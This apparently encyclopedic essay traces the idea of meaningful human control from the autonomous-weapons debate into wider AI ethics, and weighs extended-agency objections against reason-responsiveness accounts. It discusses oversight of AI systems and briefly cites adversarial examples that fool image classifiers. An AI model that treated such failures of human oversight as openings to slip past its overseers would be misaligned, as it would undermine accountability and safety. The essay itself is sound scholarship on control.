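# Meaningful human control when agency is shared between people and technology

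## What meaningful human control is and what it was meant to secure

Meaningful human control is human control over a technical system that, according to its advocates, is enough for the system to be used lawfully and for someone to be responsible for the outcome. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats wanted a name for the control that a soldier has when firing a rifle and that seems to be lost when a weapon picks its own targets. It has since spread to the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) more broadly. Its critics, few of whom want machines to run unsupervised, object that people and technologies now share the work of perceiving, judging and deciding, so the person whom the rules put in charge may not have the control that rule-makers assume.

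### Where the phrase came from

Governments and campaigners spoke of "human control" over weapons before anyone called for that control to be meaningful. Human Rights Watch (2012) reported that some experts expected fully autonomous weapons, able to select and engage targets without human intervention, within 20 to 30 years. It argued that such weapons would not comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. That November, the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

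Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal controls on weapons, added the word "meaningful" because it thought the British government's promise of human control was empty without it. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) draws on two official statements. A minister had told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports a target to one that fires based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. The two statements are compatible because somebody sets the parameters of any mission, however autonomous the weapon, so a promise of human control alone excludes almost nothing. Article 36 called for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over individual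 attacks.

The United Nations took up the language within the year. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty framework that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed to hold expert talks on autonomous weapons. At that meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013) said there should always be meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions. By the expert talks in May 2014, many states were ready to welcome the concept as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more study.

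In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credited Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control" and observed that people had begun to use it without saying what humans should control. They could mean the weapon system, its "critical functions" (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or individual attacks, and each is a different demand. A commander who can switch a weapon on and off has some control over the weapon, but may have none over any of the attacks it carries out in between. In 2019 states endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus went no further. In March 2026 delegates were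 still disputing the term "human control" itself.

The phrase "meaningful human control" gained support partly because it was vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that its "constructive ambiguity" let states with opposed positions use the same words. They add that it spared everyone a hopeless argument over how to define autonomous weapons. The British Ministry of Defence had defined an autonomous weapon as one that understands higher-level intent, which no existing machine does. The American definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated, covers missile shields already in service and arguably landmines. States can discuss how much control people ought to have over any weapon without choosing between these definitions.

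It also made the phrase easy to apply in other fields. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) discusses its use in automated vehicles, recommender systems, medicine and care. Its driving example is a person who must take over from a partly automated car but does not have time to react. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* applies the term to software that wrongly rejects a job applicant, and to ride prices that soar while people flee a terrorist attack. In public administration, TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* connects it with police forces that experiment with predictive algorithms. A post on a BMJ blog about software that advises doctors proposes that patients should have control over the data such software uses. This broadens the original idea, since the campaigners at Geneva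 were concerned with the person who uses the machine, and the post also considers the person on whom it is used. The original sense remains influential in weapons policy. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) writes that most proposals for managing the risks of AI-enabled weapons still rely heavily on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment.

### Three things it was meant to secure

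Amoroso and Tamburrini try to define meaningful human control by asking what the human is there to do. They identify three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the human is meant to keep conduct lawful and safe; as an "accountability attractor", to ensure that a person is responsible; and as a "moral agency enactor", to ensure respect for those affected.

The law of war chiefly requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take feasible precautions. It is not obvious that people do this well. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might one day do it better, since they feel neither fear nor anger and their programmers can make them slow to fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may come to match or outperform soldiers on average, but reply that in particular cases a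 machine can make mistakes that a human operator would easily notice. For example, researchers who set out to fool image-recognition systems have got them to classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Because people and machines make different kinds of mistakes, a person in the process can catch some of the machine's.

Safety is a good argument for human control only where the human does catch the errors. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn against overrating human control, pointing out that a self-driving car does not get drunk. Safety therefore favours whichever arrangement produces fewer unlawful or dangerous outcomes, whether or not it puts a person in control. Experiments and records of use are needed to find out which arrangement that is.

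The demand for a responsible person has a different source, the worry about responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, raised the problem for machines that learn. Their makers and operators cannot in principle predict everything the machines will do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended the problem to a weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Neither the programmer nor the commander chose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that fighting justly requires someone who can answer for the deaths the weapon causes, and concluded that using it would be wrong.

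Susanne Burri, whose objection Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, thinks a conscientious commander can close the gap by deploying the weapon only where she knows that it can identify targets it may permissibly attack. If she deploys it elsewhere, she is to blame. To examine whether a commander can know this, Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a definition of control from Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give some order that would bring it about, the outcome would not occur without that order, and both conditions hold in all relevantly similar situations. This last requirement is hard to meet with the Israeli Harpy NG, a munition that circles for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. By the end of that time, the radar may be beside a school, which the munition cannot detect because it registers only the radar signal. The commander who launched it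 could not vouch for every situation it would meet, and she can say so in her defence.

Engineers, manufacturers and the officials who reviewed the weapon have defences too. Each can argue that their role was small or that they could not have foreseen the conditions on the battlefield, and international criminal law requires intent or knowledge for a conviction. Making the state pay compensation regardless of fault would help the victims, but Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that it does not replace punishing individuals, because reparation and punishment serve different ends. Their argument is strongest for weapons that roam for hours and weaker for a fixed installation with a short list of expected threats, where a commander has much better grounds for predicting the effects of her order.

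Respect for those affected is the most contested of the three. Sparrow argues that even in war an attacker must acknowledge the enemy's personhood, and that nobody does so if no human decides whether that particular person lives or dies. Burri answers that a robot running its algorithm shows no more disrespect than a lion shows its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this reply reduces a decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. One can also reply that the complaint is against the people who sent the robot. However, Sparrow's argument also seems to count against ordinary artillery, because a gunner who shells a map reference considers no individual either. The argument is easier to accept in civilian life. When TU Delft asks for "dignified consideration" for a job applicant whom software has misjudged, the employer has time to read the applicant's file.

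An arrangement can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. An army might name one officer to answer for everything a weapon does. A court would then have someone to try, but nobody would be safer, and trying the officer would hardly be fair if they could not have known what the weapon would do. A fully automatic system might make fewer mistakes than any crew without settling who is to blame or whether people are treated with respect. A panel that considers every case at length may treat people with great respect and still decide badly or too late. Any new version of the ideal therefore has to secure safety, responsibility and respect, and each has to be shown separately.

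### The assumption about human capacities

All three purposes give the human a task because of what humans can do. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) uses the ability to make choices and act as a working definition of agency. On a capacity-based account, something is an agent because of its own properties, such as reason or intention. On a relational account, agency also depends on how things interact. Early writing on meaningful human control relies on the capacity-based account, mostly without arguing for it. It requires a human because humans can reason, interpret context and make value judgments.

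Article 36's definition of 2013 shows the assumption at work. It sets three requirements for control over an attack:

- **Information.** The operator and those who plan the attack know enough about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason why any specific object has been suggested as a target.
- **Action.** A human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
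- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

Each item requires an agent with certain abilities. Information about context is useful only to someone who can interpret it, and accountability makes sense only for someone who could have chosen otherwise. In discussing proportionality, Article 36 explains that no formula determines how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage, so someone has to make a moral judgment, and that the law draws its force from people who are free to break it and choose to comply. In a later statement, Article 36 asks more directly for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings" in each individual attack.

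Article 36 recognised that a capable person can be present and useless. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) says that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not exercise meaningful control. Its briefing for members of parliament (2015) makes the same point about a person who presses a button on a computer's instruction. Such an operator has every capacity the definition could require but uses none of them. The proposed remedy is to supply the missing information and limit each decision to a single attack, in the expectation that the operator will then exercise judgment. Critics doubt this, arguing that working with the machine itself alters what the operator perceives and judges.

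Three years later, Roff and Moyes (2016) gave a longer definition in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the Geneva talks written in partnership with Article 36. Its elements are predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard. These apply before, during and after a conflict, so design, training and later investigation all count towards control. Roff and Moyes accept that different people will act at different points, that the user depends on information from a wider system, and that over-confidence in such a system can bias the user's judgment. They also accept that another system or process may make the timely intervention when events move too fast for people, but they hold that accountability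 must rest with "some human or set of humans".

Advocates of meaningful human control began the move from individual control, held by an identifiable person such as an operator or commander, towards system-level control, which is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines, rules and organisations. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took this further in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which redefined the ideal by two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and its outcomes must be traceable to a person who understands it.

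### Who controls the shot?

An air-defence unit with a radar, a radar operator, a commander and an interceptor missile, for example, is a small socio-technical system, meaning a set of people, technologies, procedures and institutions that work together to produce an outcome. An object appears at the edge of the radar's range. Software compares its speed, height and course with stored patterns and displays the symbol for "hostile missile" on the operator's screen. The operator reports a hostile missile, the commander orders a launch, and the interceptor destroys the object.

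Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, note that many nations already run air and missile defences in automatic modes under human supervision, so that simultaneous threats do not overwhelm a ship or a base. UNIDIR thought systems like these worth studying because they had caused so little alarm. They target objects, usually with nobody inside, but they can still endanger people if they target an occupied aircraft that is off course or intercept a threat over a city.

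Diplomats usually sort such arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of decision and action. If the commander approves each launch, she is in the loop. If the battery fires by itself unless she stops it in the seconds available, she is on the loop. If she can neither approve nor stop a launch, she is out of the loop. In the story as told, she is in the loop. The radar's software is a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends an action while a person formally decides. Bode distinguishes software that describes a situation, predicts what will happen or advises on what to do. In a unit whose standing orders are to shoot down hostile missiles, the hostile symbol comes close to advice, even though it looks like description.

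The commander meets Article 36's definition fairly well, since she acts and will answer for the act. Her information is weaker, because she knows that the software has labelled the object but may not know why. Himmelreich's definition of control locates the weakness more exactly. She has complete control over whether the interceptor launches, because it launches only on her order. She has much less control over whether the unit shoots down a missile and spares an airliner, because her order secures that outcome only when the label is right, and she has no independent way of telling when it is.

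It is hard to find anyone else who has the rest. The operator passed on what the screen showed. The engineers set the software's thresholds years earlier, without this object in mind, and the officers who wrote the standing orders relied on the engineers. Suppose the object was an airliner. Safety depended on whether somebody in the unit could have caught the error in time. Responsibility is hard to assign, because the commander gave the order but had reason to believe what she saw, and the people who shaped what she saw gave no order. Perhaps no one at any stage considered that there might be passengers, which would be a failure of respect.

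Perhaps it is a mistake to look for one person who has control. The unit as a whole sees, judges and acts, and its designers, rule-makers and crew can all arrange it well or badly. Can the unit be under meaningful human control even though no individual in it has enough control? If not, what should replace control to secure safe conduct, a responsible person and respect for those affected?

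## The argument that extended agency defeats individual control

If an air-defence unit perceives, judges and acts as a whole, it may seem that nobody inside it is in control. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion from extended agency, the idea that people and technologies can jointly perceive, decide and act. The idea's several sources differ in how large a role they leave the individual.

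### Thinking with tools and acting with them

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed that the environment can play an active part in thinking, a position they called "active externalism". In their best-known example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, he believed it before he opened the notebook. They rely on a parity principle, which holds that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

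Clark and Chalmers set conditions so that not every telephone directory counts as part of someone's mind. Otto must use the notebook constantly, have it to hand, trust what it contains, and have consciously endorsed the information in the past. Critics object that a notebook works quite differently from memory. Some later defenders agree, and say that tools are worth having because they add what the brain cannot do. A radar operator meets some of the original conditions, because she relies on her screen throughout her shift and trusts it. But she cannot have already endorsed the label "hostile missile" for an object that appeared two seconds ago. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the label is hardly one of her beliefs, even if reading the screen is part of how she thinks.

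The extended mind thesis is about cognition, and the claim that people and technologies also share in action goes further. For instance, a doctor and an ultrasound machine together reach a diagnosis that neither could have reached alone, so one might credit both with a part in it. On this view, the doctor still does part of the diagnosing.

According to the hybrid-agency thesis, when people and technologies act together, only the combination is an agent. Sadjad Soltanzadeh, a philosopher of technology who named the thesis and rejects it, attributes it to three writers. Bruno Latour treats networks of people and things as more basic than their members. Karen Barad holds that relations come before the objects they relate, so agency cannot belong to an object. Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that agency is never purely human or purely technological, because technologies always stand between people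 and the world they act on. Latour does not fit the thesis neatly, since he also says that an agent is whatever makes a difference to a state of affairs, and a single radar or a single commander can do that.

If the hybrid-agency thesis were true, individual control would be impossible, because a commander who is not an agent cannot control anything. Soltanzadeh finds the thesis too problematic to accept, because the law has to hold individuals liable for what they do and it is hard to say where a hybrid ends. The case against individual control therefore has to rest on the weaker idea that people and technologies share in cognition and action.

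### Soltanzadeh's objections to relying on human capacities

In 2024 Soltanzadeh used that idea to raise three objections to rules on human oversight that rely on the capacity-based account of agency.

One argument is that the capacities needed for control may belong to the interaction between a person and a technology, and to neither alone. An operator cannot detect a distant missile without a radar, and the radar produces no awareness of the missile unless an operator, or something in her place, uses it. A rule that requires the operator's judgment of the threat therefore requires something she does not have by herself. Soltanzadeh applies this point to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control. One condition is that outcomes be traceable to an individual, which is impossible if the decision emerges from the interaction. The other is that the system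 respond to human reasons, which presupposes that reasons form in a human head and that tools merely serve them. Soltanzadeh finds this assumption in Elizabeth Anscombe's and Joseph Raz's theories of action, which underlie the condition and predate the idea that tools can take part in reasoning. Soltanzadeh treats control as a one-way relation in which one party has power over another, and concludes that people cannot meaningfully be in control where technologies influence decisions in ways that neither users nor designers determined.

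Working with technology can also weaken people's abilities. People who work with automated systems tend to defer to them and to lose skills they no longer practise. A rule may therefore require overseers to have a skill that they gradually lose by doing the job.

Soltanzadeh considers the remaining objection the most fundamental. An operator who can stay alert and intervene at the right moment can also tire, become frightened, form biases and lose concentration. An army that recruits her for her judgment also gets these other capacities, and nothing guarantees that her judgment will determine what she does at a given moment. Faster or more accurate machines would not solve this problem, because it comes from assigning people roles based on what they could do.

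Soltanzadeh still considers capacities a good basis for human rights, which belong to a slave as much as to a feudal lord, however little influence the slave has. This is a large concession here, because one aim of meaningful human control was respect for those affected. The reason for considering a person before a weapon kills them lies in what that person is, not in how much difference they make to an air-defence unit. Soltanzadeh's objections concern the overseer, so they do not weaken the claims of the person the weapon might kill.

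### What the setting does to an operator

Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, examines how the technology around an operator narrows what the operator can do as a moral agent. Her concern is weapons in which software picks out possible targets and a person still has to approve the attack. She rejects the "instrumentalist" view that technologies are neutral tools for a user's purposes. She describes the weapon as an arrangement of sensors, networks, software and people, and the person inside it comes to see the battlefield in the terms that the system offers. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The system offers a list of "objects of interest", and the operator chooses from it but somebody or something else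 has drawn it up.

Schwarz takes her standard of moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent must know enough to foresee the likely results, be free of undue influence, and decide by a process that is the agent's own. Schwarz finds that AI-enabled weapons create cognitive, epistemic and temporal obstacles to meeting this standard.

People handle routine matters automatically and save deliberation for weighty ones. The cognitive obstacle is that a quick answer from a computer encourages the automatic response even when the matter is weighty. Drawing on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, Schwarz adds that we infer other people's intentions from their behaviour because we cannot see into their heads, and that we do the same with a machine whose workings are hidden. The user then sees the machine as an expert and feels like a novice.

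An operator who receives a doubtful order from a commander probably knows something of the commander's background, training and prejudices, and can ask whether one of them explains the order. The epistemic obstacle is that she has no such knowledge of a classifier. With long experience she might learn where it goes wrong, but engineers keep updating the software, so she may be learning the errors of a version that is no longer in use.

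Finally, the operator may have no time to intervene. Automated ship defences such as Phalanx complete an engagement within seconds. Schwarz cites Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that being able to change a machine's course does not prevent disaster if we lack the information to know when to do so.

These obstacles are serious, but some are easier to change than others. Schwarz illustrates the opacity of machine learning with a neural network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the pictures. The researchers who built it had put the flaw in on purpose to find out whether people would notice, and many more people did once they could see which parts of a picture the network relied on. Time pressure also varies, and people who have an hour to check a list of targets can deliberate in a way that they can't in ten seconds.

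Schwarz doubts that anyone can keep the control needed for a morally meaningful decision with such weapons. She still thinks the concept of meaningful human control is useful in law, as a way to safeguard a minimum of human involvement and to resist the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. She holds that only people can show mercy or act on pity, and she objects that the weapons deprive people of the conditions for exercising such abilities. Her argument is a reason to restore those conditions, or to ban weapons that rule them out, but it does not support a theory of agency in which human abilities cease to matter.

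Boutin and Woodcock (2024), both lawyers, start from a similar picture but keep the ideal of control. In *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, they object that current approaches often overlook how far military processes are distributed among people and machines, with technology mediating between them. They want the concept to cover military AI in general, beyond autonomous weapons, and want more weight placed on the stages before deployment, through what they call "compliance by design". Their work shows that one can accept that decisions are distributed and still look for control, provided one looks earlier than the moment of firing.

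### The case in steps

These arguments can be combined into a single case against individual control:

1. In many of the settings that rules on human control cover, people and technologies produce decisions together, and the technology influences those decisions in ways that neither users nor designers determined.
2. When an outcome emerges from such interaction, nobody can trace it to an individual.
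3. Control runs one way, so a person whose decisions a machine helps to shape is not in control of what follows.
4. Adding a capable person does not restore control, because working with the machine may erode her abilities, or fatigue and deference may prevail over them.
5. So no individual is in control.

The second and third steps are separate routes to the conclusion. The fourth shuts off the obvious remedy.

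Technologies clearly influence decisions, but the argument's opening step also claims that neither users nor designers determined that influence, which is doubtful. Engineers who set a radar's thresholds by hand did determine how it would sort a fast, low object from a slow, high one, even if they chose badly. The claim is much more plausible for software that learns its own rules. Schwarz quotes a programmer of AlphaGo, the system that beat a leading player at the board game Go, as saying that the moves it came up with were out of his team's hands. The argument therefore applies only to some decision-support systems, depending on how they were built.

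#### Does an emergent outcome have no author?

Someone who mixes bleach with an acid cleaner in a closed room produces chlorine gas. Neither bottle contained the gas, but if the person knew what would happen, anyone would hold them responsible. A person can therefore be responsible for an outcome that emerges from an interaction. Their responsibility depends on whether they could foresee the outcome and were in a position to prevent it.

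Under the tracing condition that Soltanzadeh attacks, an outcome can be traced to an engineer who understands the system, even if the engineer was not the source of each decision. Emergence is a problem for tracing when it makes outcomes unforeseeable, and that problem is the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

In *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, the philosopher Mason Cash asks whether extended entities might bear responsibility "in addition to or in place of" individuals. The commander is relieved of responsibility only if the extended entity bears it in her place. The fact that she and the technology produced an outcome together does not establish this, just as two burglars are not relieved of individual responsibility merely because they acted together.

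Soltanzadeh concedes that tracing can work where humans and machines function independently of each other. But tracing seems to depend on foresight, and a close interaction can offer more of it than a distant one. The Harpy munition is about as independent of its user as a weapon can be, and a commander who uses it has the least idea of what will happen. A radar and its operator interact all the time, but a unit that has kept good records may know quite well how often the pair mistakes an airliner for something else.

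#### Must control run one way?

Engineers use the word "control" for arrangements in which influence runs both ways. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and heats in proportion to the shortfall, so the room acts on the thermostat as constantly as the thermostat acts on the room. Let *r* be the temperature on the dial, *T* the temperature of the room, *T₀* the temperature that the room would have without heating, and *k* the strength of the thermostat's response. The room settles where

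*T* = *T₀* + *k*(*r* − *T*), which gives *T* = (*T₀* + *kr*) / (1 + *k*).

With the dial at 20 degrees, *T₀* at 5 and *k* at 29, the room settles at 19.5 degrees. If colder weather lowers *T₀* to 0, the room cools only to about 19.3. A heater with a fixed output would have let it cool by the full five degrees. The thermostat keeps control because the room's temperature influences it.

The same formula shows how this sort of control breaks down. If the sensor reads two degrees too low, the thermostat responds to *r* − (*T* − 2), and the room settles at about 21.4 degrees. Every part of the loop responds as it should, but the temperature is wrong. The air-defence commander is in the same position when the software labels an airliner as a missile. The false reading damages her control, but the radar's influence on her decision does not in itself, since without the radar she would have nothing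 to respond to.

Influence does run one way in part of the example, because somebody chooses 20 degrees and the room does not affect that choice. Soltanzadeh's complaint is much stronger where a technology affects the goal itself. This would happen if a targeting system counted the targets that a unit processes each day and the unit's officers gradually came to treat a high count as the purpose of their work.

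#### Sharing a cause and sharing control

When a launch requires two officers to turn two keys, each has some control over it but not sole control, because neither can launch alone and either can prevent a launch. Himmelreich's definition, which the previous section applied to the commander, is compatible with this because it does not require her to be the only cause. She controls the launch of the interceptor even though many other people and machines contributed to it.

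Advocates of human control have rarely meant sole control. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, Heather Roff, who wrote the 2016 definition with Moyes, has complained that the phrase has come to mean a degree of physical control that nobody expects over weapons in general. An analysis in Just Security describes human control as a series of human judgments made over a system's whole life, rather than a single act such as pulling a trigger. If either is right, the finding that many contributors shape a decision does not refute these advocates, because they do not claim that one person has sole control. The finding does count against rules that name one overseer and assume that doing so is enough to ensure human control.

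#### Can abilities that may fail support control?

The objections about erosion and fatigue show that a person's presence does not guarantee her judgment, but she can have control and still fail to use it. Surgeons tire, so hospitals use checklists, second opinions and shift limits, which themselves rely on human capacities. The complaint about lost skill even depends on the capacity-based view, since losing a skill is a problem only if the skill matters. Soltanzadeh accepts that an entity's capacities limit the influence it can have, so capacities matter in the rival account too.

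The objections succeed against a narrower claim, that it is enough to place a capable person beside a machine without ensuring that they use that capability. How much the objections matter in practice depends on how often people defer to the machine or are too tired to exercise control, and we cannot determine that frequency by arguing about the nature of agency.

The conclusion that no individual is in control is partly true of the air-defence commander. She lacks control over whether the unit spares an airliner, but a second sensor or another minute might give her a good deal of it. If the technology defeated her control simply by taking part in her decision, adding a second sensor would reduce her control further.

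### Whether an extended mind makes an extended agent

Another reply is that tools can form part of a person's thinking without forming part of the person who acts. Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, holds that autonomous agency stays with the conscious human being, because an autonomous agent experiences her actions as her own and is aware of her intentions and what they are about. Artefacts such as notebooks have no such experience.

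Tomczyk supports this with a later argument by Chalmers himself. Chalmers argues that consciousness requires information to be directly available for the overall control of behaviour. Information in a notebook is only indirectly available, because it has to pass through the eye and the visual cortex before it reaches the parts of the brain that direct action. So even if Otto's memory extends to the notebook, his consciousness does not. Tomczyk adds that a self has no location, so it makes little sense to say that part of it is outside the body.

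She also asks what we would do if Otto committed a crime that he could remember only with his notebook's help. If the agent were Otto together with his notebook, it seems we would have to punish both. She does not treat this odd consequence as proof against extended agents. We would have to accept such consequences if there were good theoretical grounds for extended agents, but she finds none.

Tomczyk considers a case from research on wheelchairs controlled by brain signals. The user intends to move the chair, but a fault passes control to the chair's own software, which happens to make the movement the user intended. Tomczyk denies that the user has moved the chair. The movement matched the user's wishes but was not the user's action, because its immediate cause was the software's operation and not the user's intention.

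Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza disagree with her about where the agent ends. They argue that once someone has consciously adopted a device and integrated it deeply, it is part of the agent and no longer threatens the agent's autonomy from outside, any more than a good memory does. This should trouble anyone who uses the extended mind to argue against individual control. The worry that a machine is steering its operator makes sense only if the two are separate. If a tool is part of a person's mind, whatever it contributes to a decision is that person's own contribution, and they have more control with it than without it.

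Tomczyk agrees that a person who suddenly loses such a device is in important respects a different agent, and that the law should take account of this. But she insists that a human had to choose the device in the first place, that this choice has to be free, and that the user should check from time to time that the device is still reliable.

Tomczyk's requirements are easy to apply to someone who buys a smartwatch but hard to apply to a soldier or a nurse, because the armed forces issue the radar and the hospital installs the diagnostic software without waiting for each employee to endorse it. Under her conditions, a decision that relies heavily on such a system may not be autonomous, even though the only conscious agent involved is human. Her reply therefore gives a reason not to blame the radar, or the radar and operator as a pair, when something goes wrong, but it does not establish that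 the operator was in control. She also confines her argument to systems that include only one person, so it leaves open whether a whole military unit can be an agent.

### Devices that add to agency and devices that reduce it

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) separate the question of what makes up a thinking system from the question of what makes up an agent, and then ask how a device affects its user. They discuss "AI extenders", which perform substantial cognitive tasks as part of the user's own thinking. Because an extender is not autonomous, a person with an extender acts as one extended agent rather than as two agents working together.

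They count someone as a moral agent if three conditions hold. The person can make free choices, can deliberate about what to do in the light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. They then imagine six people. In three cases, a device supplies what was missing:

- Mari has a severe personality disorder and cannot control her impulses well enough to choose freely. A wearable device that improves her impulse control makes free choice possible.
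- Riku does not notice when he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotion in faces and voices lets him take other people's feelings into account.
- Lisa knows what she ought to do but is too depressed to start. A device that follows her moods and boosts her motivation helps her to act, though Telakivi and colleagues think that motivation is harder to supply than the rest.

In the other three cases, the user starts out as a full moral agent and loses something by using the device. Reko lets an assistant plan his days until his choices are no longer his own. Jari buys a memory enhancer that gives him vivid false memories, and he reasons from them. Sari leaves difficult moral decisions to a "moral enhancer" and finds that she no longer cares about doing right, because its prompts do not feel like her own.

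The examples are invented, so they show what is possible, not how often it happens. They still refute the general claim that relying on technology for part of one's thinking reduces one's agency. With the helmet, Riku can answer for his conduct in situations where it would otherwise have been unfair to blame him. The radar operator is like Riku in that she could not take account of a distant aircraft without the radar. But if the radar shows her things that are not there, she is like Jari.

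Telakivi and colleagues notice that we tend to describe the two groups differently. Mari and her device seem to make up one moral agent, whereas Reko seems to be an agent whom a device holds back. They suggest that the capacities needed for moral agency can help us decide, case by case, what belongs to the agent. This has some appeal, but it risks counting a device as part of the person when it helps and as an outside influence when it harms. The same assistant might then be part of Reko's agency in March and outside it in June, with no change in how it works. For assigning responsibility, it may be better to set aside the question of where the agent ends and ask whether Reko could still choose, reason and act. Telakivi and colleagues report a similar view from Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who hold that the hardest questions about responsibility and manipulation stay the same whether we call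 a device part of the mind or an influence on it.

Telakivi and colleagues also think it important that people can stop using an extender, and warn that this may be difficult once an ability has weakened. Their example is a taxi driver who navigates the city expertly with an app but would be lost without it. She could practise with the app off on quiet days, but an operator at an air-defence post cannot switch off the radar to find out how well she judges without it.

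## Control redefined as responsiveness to human reasons

The theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018 treats people, machines and rules as one system. On their account, the system is under meaningful human control if what it does depends on the right human reasons, and if somebody understands it well enough to answer for it. Nobody has to be holding the controls, and a unit may be under control even if its operator cannot do her job without a radar. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this theory with engineers' usual focus on how a controller acts on a machine. The theory is mainly about how closely the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, intentions and goals.

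### Control over one's own actions

The theory comes out of the debate on free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even though their actions have causes, such as genes and upbringing. On this view, responsibility depends on the kind of process that leads to an action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism because it implies that a person can still be responsible when a machine is part of that process. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape causes, handing a decision to a machine would seem to end human responsibility for it.

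John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, from whom Schwarz also takes her standard of moral agency, call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it over an action when the process that led to the action meets two conditions:

- The process is "moderately reason-responsive". Given a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and, in a wide enough range of circumstances, act on it.
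- The process is the person's own. She has taken responsibility for it, which means that she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for this, and has good evidence for both beliefs.

Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that they ought to go out, but be unable to. They fail the first condition. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. But a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen to rely on chance, and is still responsible for the result.

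Fischer and Ravizza had in mind conditions on processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these conditions to machines using Clark and Chalmers's idea of the extended mind. If a notebook can be part of how Otto, the man in Clark and Chalmers's example, decides where to go, an autonomous weapon can be part of how a commander carries out an attack. One can then ask whether the whole process, including the weapon, responds to reasons and belongs to someone.

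### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for a machine to respond to reasons. Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. While he is away, rain stops the match and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer won. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because he would have believed the same if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore also requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false and would hold it if it were true. A belief that meets both requirements "tracks" the truth, much as the mercury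 in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea twice. A system has to track the relevant facts, such as whether there are children at a target. It also has to track the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. For a reason *R* that calls for an action *A*, one can write the second requirement as a pair of conditionals:

1. If *R* held, the system would do *A*.
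2. If *R* did not hold, the system would not do *A*.

A battery that fired at everything would satisfy the first conditional, and one that never fired would satisfy the second. Both conditionals concern situations that may never have arisen, so a clean record does not establish that they are true. For example, the classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background would be right as long as every wolf stood in snow.

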